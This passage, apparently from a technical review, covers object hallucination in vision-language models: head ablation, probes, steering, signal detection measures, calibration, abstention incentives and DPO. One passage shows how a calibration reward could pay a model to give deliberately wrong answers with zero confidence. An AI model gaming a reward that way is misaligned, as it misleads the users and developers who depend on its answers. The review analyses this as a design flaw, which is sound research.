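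Rudman and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but are built on the same language model, and they share their two most influential heads, both in the first layer. Heads that early may just help the model read the number in the request, in which case removing them would make the number harder to read. After the heads were removed, the models could still repeat a sentence at least 96% of the time when asked, but the sentence contained no number or colour.

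### When the picture wins

Text doesn't always override the image. Lietzow and colleagues showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. With ordinary pictures, each model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. With the recoloured ones, accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%, because the models often reported the colour in the picture.

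Lietzow and colleagues then took the cases where a model correctly answered both the question about the usual colour and the question about the colour in the picture. They ablated a small set of heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total. This flipped 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models report what they see by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

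The contrast depends partly on how they chose the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture. When they instead compared two pictures under the same question, removing the resulting heads flipped up to 41% of the visual answers. The finding may also not extend to invented objects, because a picture of a blue strawberry shows a colour the model can report, while a picture of a bare desk shows nothing to report in place of an invented lamp.

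Model size seems to affect the balance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the usual colour for 18% of the recoloured objects, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so for 56%. Outside researchers can only intervene on models whose internal states they can access, and most of the models in these experiments have 3 to 10 billion parameters, so the balance could be different again in frontier models.

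### Removing parts that carry visual evidence

Researchers can also deliberately deprive a model of visual evidence and examine the resulting errors. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes removing the attention heads that contributed most to processing the image. The share of captions that another model rated accurate fell from 83% to 78% with 10 heads removed and to 66% with 20. With 50 removed, the captions relied heavily on generic language priors. But accuracy on questions about the images rose from 68% to 72% with 5 or 10 heads removed and returned to 68% with 20, so removing the same heads can harm captions without harming direct answers.

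In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct, then zeroed the neurons the probe relied on most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, zeroing five of these neurons near the end of the model cut accuracy on object identification from 100% to 91.7%. Zeroing five random neurons had no effect.

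Removing ten such neurons lowered PaliGemma-3B's score by only 0.7 points and did not lower Qwen2-VL-7B's. Both models also kept working with about half the layer's neurons removed. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates the relevant information in a fragile bottleneck late in the network, while the other two models spread it widely.

The numbers are too small to establish this. A fall from 100% to 91.7% is one question in twelve, and LLaVA's overall loss, from 54.5% to 52.5%, is a net four answers out of 200. The tests of the other two models used 100 questions, so a change of 0.7 points is less than one answer. Qwen2-VL started at 55% on those questions, although it scores 87.4% on POPE. It improved to 60% when the researchers bypassed an entire feed-forward network, so the test is poor evidence that the model is robust. The paper also reports inconsistent effects of removing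 a single neuron. Its main results show almost no effect, but a figure caption gives an average drop of about 30%.

Even if the difference between the models is real, it doesn't explain why any of them describes an object that isn't there. The probe selected neurons that predict whether an answer is right, and these neurons could encode visual evidence, general confidence or a tendency towards one answer. Mann and colleagues did not use activation patching, which might have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The difference would still matter for how far other findings generalize, because so much of the work on internal states uses LLaVA-1.5-7B.

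They also intervened on the image by hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention, which cut accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Yet how sharply a model focused its attention barely predicted whether its answer was right. Wang and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA attends as strongly to the image for invented objects as for real ones. The models need to attend to the relevant region, but doing so doesn't ensure that they use the information in it.

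### A worker and an excavator

Zhou (2026) directly tested whether a model uses spatial evidence that a probe can read, in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*. Zhou made 355 pairs of construction scenes by pasting the same worker close to an excavator in one scene and well away from it in the other, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether the worker was in danger of being struck. The models could answer only "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

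Qwen called 76% of the distant workers endangered, and InternVL called all of them endangered. Yet linear probes could often distinguish near workers from distant ones. When comparing one picture of each kind, from scenes not used to train the probes, they ranked the near one higher 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The models' own scores for "HAZARD" ranked the near one higher only 68% and 63% of the time.

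Zhou also scored the same scenes with no worker in them. A score above zero favours "HAZARD".

| | No worker | Worker far away | Worker close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL: average score | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: share called hazardous | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5: average score | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |
| InternVL3.5: share called hazardous | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by only 0.62 more. The worker's position therefore does affect the models' scores, but the presence of a worker and an excavator together affects them two to three times as much and seems to override the spatial evidence. In InternVL, the excavator and the wording of the question were enough to produce the false alarm before any worker was added.

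No intervention identified a part of the model responsible for the bias. Removing the eight heads in Qwen whose attention to the image differed most between near and far scenes reduced the gap between near-scene and far-scene scores by about 11%, but barely changed the scores of far scenes. Steering against a direction that predicted false alarms had practically no effect. Intervening on another set of heads reduced false alarms but also made the model miss real hazards, and Zhou could get the same result by raising the answer threshold.

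Patching had a more dramatic effect. Swapping the final position's states between near and far scenes late in the model reversed the gap. This is less informative than it seems, because the output layer uses only that position, so a swap just before the output layer would transfer almost anything that affects the answer.

One method worked better than changing the threshold. Zhou used the probe as a switch, steering Qwen away from "HAZARD" only when the probe indicated a distant worker. Qwen correctly cleared 57.5% of the distant workers while flagging 77.5% of the near ones. A stricter threshold that flagged the same share of near workers would have cleared only 35.5% of the distant ones. Without the switch, the same steering did no better than changing the threshold. In InternVL, steering did not change any answer at any strength tested, because the bias towards "HAZARD" was too large.

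So the spatial evidence could have improved Qwen's answers if it had influenced them more. The switch is an external classifier, though, so its success shows that the evidence is usable, but not that Qwen has an unused mechanism for applying it. On 140 real photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of 70 violations but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes, and Zhou's probe did little better than chance. The probe may have learned something specific to the edited pictures, such as how close the worker stands to the frame. In real scenes, the evidence might be missing or present in a form that this probe can't detect.

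### Steering against priors and false premises

The construction study concerns a learned association, whereas Rudman and colleagues studied deference to a user's false statement. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SHARP*, tried to separate these two causes of error and correct both. To provoke reliance on text priors, they used questions that the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. To provoke deference, they used questions with a false premise. For each cause, they averaged the model's states before correct answers and subtracted the average before hallucinated ones, which gave the vectors $v_T$ for text priors and $v_C$ for conflict with the user. They then added a mixture of the two at the tenth layer as the model wrote:

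$$h' = h + \alpha\left(\beta v_T + (1-\beta) v_C\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the model receives only the correction for text priors, and with $\beta = 0$ only the one for deference.

On POPE's adversarial questions, steering raised accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8% in LLaVA-NeXT, from 82.1% to 83.9% in Qwen-VL and from 75.8% to 76.8% in LLaVA-1.5. In captioning, it cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 52.8% to 34.8%, but the model also named fewer of the objects that were there. Its recall fell from 77.3% to 59.7%, even though its captions were as long as before on average. LLaVA-NeXT's recall rose slightly, however, and on another captioning benchmark LLaVA-1.5 covered a little more of each picture while inventing fewer objects.

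Wu and colleagues also trained probes that could distinguish between hallucinations from the two causes. But the two sets contain different kinds of question, so a probe could succeed by detecting the kind of question instead of the cause.

The steering results give more reason to doubt that the vectors isolate separate causes. Either vector alone improved accuracy on POPE, even though POPE's questions contain no false claims for the model to defer to. This may be because both vectors partly encode a general readiness to push back, since the right response was to admit ignorance in one set of questions and to reject the premise in the other. *Revis* (2026), a later steering study, reports that simple difference vectors mix several features, and tries to separate those features before steering. A convincing separation would require each vector to reduce only its own kind of error.

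## Measuring sensitivity, answer thresholds and confidence

Several interventions in the previous sections raised a model's accuracy on questions about absent objects. The model may have become better at telling bare desks from desks with lamps, or it may only have become less likely to answer "yes", whether or not a lamp is present. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two changes, but psychologists measure them separately using signal detection theory.

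### Sensitivity and the answer threshold

The theory assumes that each photograph gives the model some amount of evidence for a lamp. Across photographs, this amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for photographs without a lamp and at a higher value, $d'$, for photographs with one. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold, $k$.

A tester can't observe the evidence, only two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of photographs with a lamp for which the model answers "yes", and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of photographs without a lamp for which it does. The function $z$ converts a share of a bell curve into a distance from the centre in standard deviations, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Under the theory's assumptions, $z(F) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$, which gives

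$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

In the first formula, $k$ cancels out, leaving only the model's sensitivity. The second simplifies to $k - d'/2$, the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two curves. A negative $c$ means the model is biased towards answering "yes", and a positive $c$ means it is biased towards "no".

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 photographs that show a lamp and 100 that don't, trains it on preferences between captions, and tests it again.

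| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82.5% |
| $z(H)$ | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.52 | −1.04 |
| $d'$ | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| $c$ | −0.38 | +0.10 |

The model now reports half as many nonexistent lamps but misses twice as many real ones. If its sensitivity had stayed at exactly 1.81 while its false alarm rate fell to 15%, it would still have found 78% of the lamps. The extra sensitivity therefore accounts for finding about two more lamps in every hundred, and with so few photographs, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

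Users may still want a higher threshold. Someone who relies on the model to describe a room might prefer that it occasionally miss a lamp rather than report one that isn't there. But a developer can get this effect without training, by requiring a higher probability before accepting a "yes".

The same formulas apply to two results from the section on reading internal states. Li and colleagues retrained a model's output layer and tested it on photographs with masked objects. Kim and colleagues replaced models' answers to POPE's adversarial questions with answers from a detector for unsupported words.

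| Change | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained output layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 51.0% → 15.8% | 1.66 → 1.92 | −0.86 → +0.04 |
| Detector, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7% → 78.2% | 31.2% → 8.5% | 1.81 → 2.15 | −0.42 → +0.30 |
| Detector, Gemma 3 12B | 85.1% → 78.0% | 20.7% → 10.1% | 1.86 → 2.05 | −0.11 → +0.25 |
| Detector, Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6% → 76.5% | 10.9% → 5.5% | 2.25 → 2.32 | +0.11 → +0.44 |

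In every row, the threshold moved more than the sensitivity did. LLaVA became somewhat better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, but for Qwen2-VL the detector did little except raise the threshold.

Even a clear rise in $d'$ doesn't prove that a model sees better, because testers usually pool many kinds of object. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 1.8 for both chairs and giraffes, but a language prior that gives it a low threshold for reporting chairs (98% hits and 60% false alarms) and a high one for giraffes (60% and 6%). Pooled over equal numbers of each, its hit rate is 79% and its false alarm rate is 33%, so $d'$ is only 1.25. Training that made the two thresholds equal would raise the pooled figure to 1.8, although the model would be no better at detecting either object. To rule this out, testers would need to calculate $d'$ separately for each kind of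 object.

### Calibration

A threshold turns evidence into an answer. Confidence is a separate output, and it can be wrong even when most answers are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration using the example of a weather forecaster, following a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement is that the match should hold for every forecast value, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

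To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here is how an imaginary model might do on 100 questions about photographs.

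| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 points |

Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 12 points, all of it from overconfidence.

A model can be perfect at either calibration or sensitivity and still be bad at the other. If half the photographs show a lamp, a model that always puts the chance of one at 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Another model might give 99% for every photograph with a lamp and 90% for every photograph without one. It separates the two without error, but its confidence is badly calibrated. A simple rescaling of its numbers would fix that, but no rescaling would give the first model any sensitivity.

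A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it gives to the word "yes", the percentage it writes when asked, or how often it gives the same answer in repeated runs. These measures can disagree. Preference training acts on the words a model writes, so it might teach a cautious tone without improving the match between the model's probabilities and its accuracy.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

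$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is greater than 0 when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3 and 90% to a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure of a lamp should say so when mistakes cost 1 point, since it can expect to gain 0.2. When they cost 3, it can expect to lose 0.6 and should abstain.

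Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues think this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains mistakes. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they tend to select models that guess well when unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* applies the same criticism to reward models, the systems that score answers during preference training. If these give higher scores to long and confident answers, training will make detailed fabrications more likely.

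The argument that benchmarks reward guessing applies to only some image benchmarks. POPE rewards guessing because a model that can't tell whether an object is present must still answer "yes" or "no". CHAIR, however, rewards leaving objects out, and MoHoBench rewards refusing. A developer who optimised for all three would push the answer threshold in different directions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. The models answered 4,326 text-only factual questions. With a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

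The safeguard reduced errors but also removed some correct answers, so it lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question when each error carried a 1-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more reliable.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question itself, a method they call an open rubric. Even without the safeguard, GPT-5's score under the 1-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more when mistakes were penalized more heavily, but still far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. They answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold,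 which is direct evidence of overconfidence.

### Whether incentives are to blame

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation entirely. It argues that a model only computes the next token, so it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, incentives can change the style of the model's output, but the model must still write something.

"I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other answer, so training can make it more likely on some questions than on others. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded text models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Even without training, a sentence about penalties changed how often models abstained in the open-rubric experiment.

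The critic is on firmer ground in doubting that incentives explain where false statements come from in the first place. Kalai and colleagues don't say that they do. Their account of pretraining has nothing to do with test scores and rests on a theorem:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of a model's output that is false. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or false, with equal numbers of each. The fraction is the ratio of valid to false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the fraction is tiny. A calibrated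 model that has to produce text like its training data will therefore nearly always name a wrong date.

"Calibrated" here describes how a model spreads probability over whole statements, not how sure it claims to be. A model asked for an unknown birthday is calibrated in this sense if it gives each of 365 dates an equal chance, though it will be wrong 364 times out of 365 if it picks one. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues can therefore say in their 2026 paper that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, even though a model that abstains on every unknown birthday could still state its confidence accurately.

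The theorem covers any prompt, including one that contains an image. When a lamp is in plain view, the photograph usually shows the answer. A question about a lamp on a desk hidden behind an open door is closer to one about an unpublished birthday, because the photograph doesn't show whether the lamp is there. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Abstaining is the right response to the question about the hidden desk, provided the model can tell that the desk is hidden.

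Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, so testing with an open rubric is slightly artificial. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers, such as "there may be a lamp behind the door".

Another difficulty is that rewarding calibration directly can encourage deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model earns $1 - (q - y)^2$, where $q$ is its stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, it can expect 0.76 points. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns the full point. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found similar behaviour in text models. Their abstentions, which the experiment counted as wrong answers, generally increased as their accuracy fell. A reward designed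 so that a model never gains by answering wrongly did not have this effect. A developer who wants calibrated captions therefore has to reward accuracy as well as calibration.

### How confident models are about what they see

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper reproduces a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice text questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, and they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Pretraining tends towards calibration because a model whose prediction error could be lowered just by rescaling its probabilities hasn't finished training, whereas later stages optimise something else. Vision-language models could lose calibration in the same way, but a comparison on text questions doesn't show that they do. Testing this would require putting the same questions about images to one model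 before and after preference training, and reporting its calibration error alongside $d'$ and $c$.

For CLOSE, Wang and Lai asked models about the objects in the models' own image captions and recorded the probability of "yes". To reject the least certain 35% of mentions, they had to set the cutoff at 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Many of Qwen's probabilities were so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounded them to exactly 1.

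Their results allow a rough check on those numbers. When they used only these probabilities to reject mentions at the 35% level, Qwen's captions for 500 photographs kept 1,018 real objects and 21 invented ones, excluding the counting script's errors. About 2% of the objects kept were therefore invented. A calibrated model that gives each object a probability above 0.9999 should be wrong about fewer than one in 10,000. Annotators may have missed some real objects that were counted among the 21, but Qwen's confidence would be justified only if nearly all 21 were real.

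These are probabilities, and any percentages the model stated in words could be better or worse. They also come from a single model after all its training, so they don't show which stage of training made it so sure.

### Predicting errors before the model answers

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank answers well. Researchers usually measure this ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

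Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four right ones have 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The wrong answer scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, so it does not measure calibration. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a $d'$ of 1.81 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90.

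Kogilathota and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states can predict an error before the model begins its answer. They gave eight models 10,000 questions about images, taken from six benchmarks, and had GPT-4 mark each answer as hallucinated or not. They used small neural networks to probe three kinds of internal state: the average output of the image encoder, the state at the last image token, and the state at the end of the question.

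The end of the question worked best. At the final layer, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models, but only 0.61 for FastVLM-7B. It was high for most types of question, such as recognising attributes (0.86). On questions about video and the order of events, where the models made the most mistakes, it fell to 0.456, slightly worse than guessing.

Even with an AUROC of 0.93, a probe can raise many false alarms when errors are fairly rare. At its best cutoff, the probe for Gemma 3 12B caught 71% of the errors, and 57% of its warnings were correct. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, which is close to Gemma's actual rate, a system that refused to answer on every warning would withhold 71 wrong answers and 53 correct ones. The researchers picked each cutoff on the same questions they used to evaluate it, so results on new questions would probably be a little worse.

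It is also uncertain what the probe detects. By the end of the question, the model's state may already indicate whether it will say "yes". Two thirds of the questions called for "yes" or "no". If a model errs mostly by saying "yes" too often, the probe could predict some mistakes just by detecting the coming answer.

Probes on the image encoder's output reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.77 for Llama 3.2. The encoder never receives the question, so its output can't indicate that the object the question asks about is missing. The probes must have learned that some pictures lead to more errors than others, perhaps because those pictures are cluttered or come from a benchmark of visual tricks.

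*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) combined many simple probes, each trained on the activations of one attention head or layer as the model wrote its answer. The combined probes reached an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.87, depending on the model and benchmark. Here, too, any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. That would include an answer from a model that recognised a bridge but gave the wrong year for its opening, which is not an error of perception.

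### Asking the model about its own caption

Wang and Lai's approach is closer to the question of absence, because it concerns only objects that the model has already reported. They asked the model about each object separately and used the probability of "yes" as a score. Without any training, this score ranked real objects above invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Adding a probe on the model's internal states raised the AUROC to 0.92 to 0.96.

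The average gain is small because the two methods mostly agree. The probe helps mainly where the separate question fails. Among objects with a similar probability of "yes", that probability scored 0.50 to 0.77 at separating real objects from invented ones, and adding the internal states raised the range to 0.65 to 0.86.

Wang and Lai then had the model back up and rewrite the caption whenever their combined score marked an object as too risky. They could choose what share of mentions to reject. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 photographs.

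| Method | Share rejected | Real objects left | Invented objects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | none | 1,232 | 422 |
| Separate question only | 20% | 1,176 | 204 |
| Question and internal states | 20% | 1,198 | 177 |
| Question and internal states | 30% | 1,103 | 86 |
| Question and internal states | 40% | 970 | 29 |
| Question and internal states | 50% | 826 | 13 |

Only the threshold changes down the last four rows. Invented objects almost disappear, but a third of the real ones are lost too. The second and third rows have the same rate of rejection, but using the internal states leaves more real objects and fewer invented ones, which no change of threshold could achieve. Both rows are also a practical improvement on the original, since they remove more than half of the invented objects while losing 3% to 5% of the real ones.

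### Confounders

A detector may succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies errors. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found two such confounders: where an object appears in a caption, and whether the model mentions it more than once.

Earlier work had reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B pays less attention to the image when it names an invented object. Zohrabi and colleagues examined captions for 5,000 photographs and found that attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, for both real and invented objects. Invented objects also tend to come later in the caption. Together, these two patterns can make invention seem linked to low attention, as these hypothetical numbers show.

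| | Real objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 80 mentions, average attention 0.50 | 20 mentions, average attention 0.52 |
| Late in the caption | 20 mentions, average attention 0.30 | 80 mentions, average attention 0.32 |
| All mentions | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Invented objects can get slightly more attention than real ones at each stage of a response but less overall, if most of them come late, when models attend less to the image. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the real data, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones at most positions, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the amount of attention doesn't explain LLaVA's inventions. Repetition also skews the overall comparison, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often.

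These surface features are powerful on their own. A detector using only a word's position and how often the object had come up reached an AUROC of 0.82. A detector using only the model's internal states reached 0.92, and one using both reached 0.94. When Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the test so that position no longer helped, the AUROC of the internal detector fell only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88.

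A harder test used invented objects from early in captions and real ones from late in captions, the reverse of the usual pattern. A detector trained in the ordinary way was right only 52.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. One trained on balanced data managed 62.3%. The researchers' solution is to train two estimators and combine them. The first, $f$, gives the probability that an object is real from balanced data. The second, $g$, gives the same probability from the surface features alone, and the combined estimate is

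$$\frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If an object appears late and only once, $g$ might be 0.6. If the internal evidence against it puts $f$ at 0.3, the combined probability that it is real is 0.39. Combining the two estimates keeps the useful surface clues and shows how much the result depends on them.

The warning also applies to Wang and Lai's probe. One of the four signs they use for training is how far the model's state has drifted from the image since the caption began, and this drift probably grows as the caption gets longer. They count only the first mention of each object, which removes the effect of repetition but not of position. Kogilathota and colleagues read the model's states before it starts the caption, so repetition and position cannot affect those states, but the type of question can.

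The problem with the wording of answers applies to *Mirage Probes*, whose probes predict whether an answer would have been much the same without the image. As a check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the words of the answers.

| Model and data | Linear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, paired questions | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, paired questions | 61% | 52% |
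| Ovis2.5-2B, all questions | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all questions | 59% | 73% |

Across all questions, the words predicted the label better than the internal states did. The probe had a modest advantage only on the pairs, which reword one question about the same image. The probes also used internal states from after the model had written its answer, so they don't predict anything in advance. The version that compares states with and without the image scored better, but this is less surprising than it looks because the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the same two conditions.

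*Mirage Probes* also proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model builds a false image internally and answers from it. In the other, it answers from the text alone. The evidence is that probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose wording gives few clues to the answer. In that set, including the question made the correct answer slightly less likely than leaving it out, whereas in the other two sets it made the correct answer more likely. This fits the proposal, but the sets differ in many other ways. The researchers call the proposal a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

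### Knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing that an object is absent

Even a detector free of confounders might detect errors rather than absence. When a user asks whether there is a lamp on the desk, an ideal error detector and an ideal absence detector could give different results.

| Photograph | Model's answer | Error detector | Absence detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the desk | "yes" | silent | silent |
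| Lamp on the desk | "no" | warns | silent |
| Bare desk | "no" | silent | warns |
| Bare desk | "yes" | warns | warns |

Predicting a wrong answer and detecting an absent object give opposite results whenever the model answers "no" to whether an object is present. Kogilathota and colleagues' probe should warn when the model overlooks a lamp that is there, so its success on yes-or-no questions can't mean that it detects absence.

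A caption's claim that an object is present is wrong exactly when the object is absent, so the labels for wrong claims and absent objects are the same. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether a probe detects that the claim is wrong or that the object is absent. As explained earlier, Wang and Lai's probe may detect only weak visual support.

The two kinds of signal would justify different answers. A reliable sign that the model is about to make a mistake is enough to justify answering "I can't tell whether there is a lamp", but answering "there is no lamp" requires evidence about the desk.

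## How preference training is applied to image descriptions

To train a model not to mention objects that are absent from a photograph, a developer can show it two captions of the same photograph and mark the better one. If the photograph shows a woman on the phone and no bench, the preferred caption might be "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and the rejected one "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". A preference dataset contains thousands of such pairs. What the model learns depends on the formula that turns each pair into a change in its weights, and on how someone decided which caption was better.

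### From a reward model to DPO

The older procedure has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives a score $r(m, x, y)$ to a caption $y$ of an image $m$ in response to a request $x$. Its training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one caption to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(m,x,y_1) - r(m,x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

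A lead of 1 point means that raters prefer the first caption 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the vision-language model, $\pi$, write captions with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(m,x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

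The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might write captions unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known solution to this objective:

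$$\pi^*(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\, e^{\,r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the accurate caption a probability of 2% and the caption with the bench 4%, and the accurate caption's reward is 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of the accurate caption rise from 1:2 to about 2.7:2. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise to about 11,000:1.

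Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(m,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,x)} + \beta \log Z(m,x)$$

A model therefore has an implicit reward for every caption, which depends on how much training has raised or lowered that caption's probability. $Z$ is practically impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible caption, but it is the same for two captions of one image and cancels when we subtract their rewards. With $y_w$ for the preferred caption and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this leaves the DPO loss:

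$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)}\right)$$

Here is the loss for the pair about the woman, with $\beta = 0.1$ and two possible results of training.

| | Accurate caption | Caption with the bench | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 4% | 0.693 |
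| Result A | 3% | 1% | 0.608 |
| Result B | 1% | 0.33% | 0.608 |

For result A, the difference inside the brackets is 0.1 × (ln 1.5 − ln 0.25), or about 0.18. Result B gives the same figure because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two captions' probabilities, which goes from 1:2 to 3:1 in both cases. The loss can therefore fall while the accurate caption becomes less likely.

### Learning preferences without the picture

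The image appears in every term of the loss, but the formula doesn't force the model to use it. The model could reach result A by making "sitting on a bench" less likely for every photograph, including those that show someone on a bench.

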